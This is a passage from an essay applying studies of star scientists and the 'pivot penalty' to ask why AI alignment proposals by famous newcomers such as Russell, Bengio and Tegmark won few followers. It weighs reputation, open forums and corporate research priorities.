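After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and non-collaborators published 8.6% more. Within five years the increase had made up for the loss. The newcomers mostly came from other fields rather than from the star's rivals, and they drew on different literature. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%.

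So outsiders can succeed in an established field despite the pivot penalty, but they were most likely to enter after the field's star had died. The stars do not seem to have blocked outsiders directly, since fewer than 1% of them were sitting on a grant-review panel of the main US funder. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star. Fewer outsiders also entered where the star's close collaborators could still limit access to grants or journals.

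This reluctance might help explain why published critiques of Scientist AI are hard to find. But it cannot be very strong among alignment researchers. Most of the people surveyed at Russell's own centre sided with Yudkowsky, and Hatfield-Dodds bet publicly against one of Omohundro's projects.

The drop among co-authors also suggests that some research around a star depends on the star's presence. Most of the recent papers on assistance games share an author with the original paper. In the life sciences, a group like that would probably shrink if its leader left.

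### What this predicts for the three proposals

These studies suggest that editors, funders and busy researchers would read proposals from Russell, Bengio and Tegmark sooner than a stranger's and judge them more kindly. But the studies give no reason to expect many of those readers to work on the ideas. The proposals' small share of recent papers is therefore not a sign that alignment researchers were unusually hostile to outsiders.

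The prediction is loose because none of these studies measured how often other people take up a famous newcomer's research programme. Reviews, citations and publication rates are only partial substitutes. The four entrants also differed in how much they changed subject. Russell and Omohundro had hardly changed at all, and Bengio's design still uses neural networks. Tegmark, who came from cosmology, moved furthest, but by 2023 he had been interested in AI for at least five years. Even his move might not rate as a large pivot on the main version of Hill and colleagues' score, which covers only the previous three years.

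If the four moved less far from their earlier work than their fame in other subjects suggests, their limited following owes less to the pivot penalty and more to the objections to their proposals and the work it would take to test them. Tegmark had the kind of ally that helped the PhD applicants, since Omohundro already knew the field, but their plan did not spread quickly.

### Why alignment may be different

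Alignment is much younger than the life sciences, and most of its researchers trained in other fields. When Russell published the first paper on assistance games in 2016, few people had worked on alignment for much longer than he had. By 2023, when Bengio and Tegmark published their proposals, other researchers had spent years developing methods for language models, so newcomers had more to learn.

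The pivot penalty persists even when a subject is new to everyone. Hill and colleagues also found it in research on COVID-19, using a set of about 95,500 papers from 2020. The comparison with AI alignment is imperfect, because virologists had decades of relevant experience with other viruses, while nobody had comparable experience of superhuman machines.

Reputation may count for more in a young field. An honour helped papers most when their quality was hard to judge, and a plan for controlling a machine that does not exist yet is very hard to judge. Reputation would therefore have helped all three proposals at first. The advantage should fade as experiments give people better evidence than the author's name.

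Much of the alignment debate takes place on open forums such as LessWrong, where nobody needs a referee's approval to publish. A famous author therefore gains less from lenient reviewers and gets objections sooner. Bengio's first essay had critical replies within a day. Names still matter on open platforms, though. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack of proposals for internet standards, in which the abbreviation "et al." sometimes hid an author's name by chance. People were less likely to download a proposal when a high-status author's name was hidden. Forums also have their own well-known figures, and a Turing Award may impress their regular readers less than it would impress a journal editor.

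The largest difference may be that companies do so much of the research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin could not systematically identify scientists who worked in industry, so their results apply mainly to people who choose their own topics. Hill and colleagues found that inventors tend to make either very small pivots or very large ones. They suggest this is partly because companies assign inventors to projects and may tell a whole group to keep going or to start something new.

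A university researcher who finds Scientist AI convincing can start working on it next month, but a researcher at Google or OpenAI first has to convince a manager who has a model to release. A convinced manager could move thirty people onto it at once, more than the highest estimate of how many were working on it in 2025. Uptake in companies could therefore stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly.
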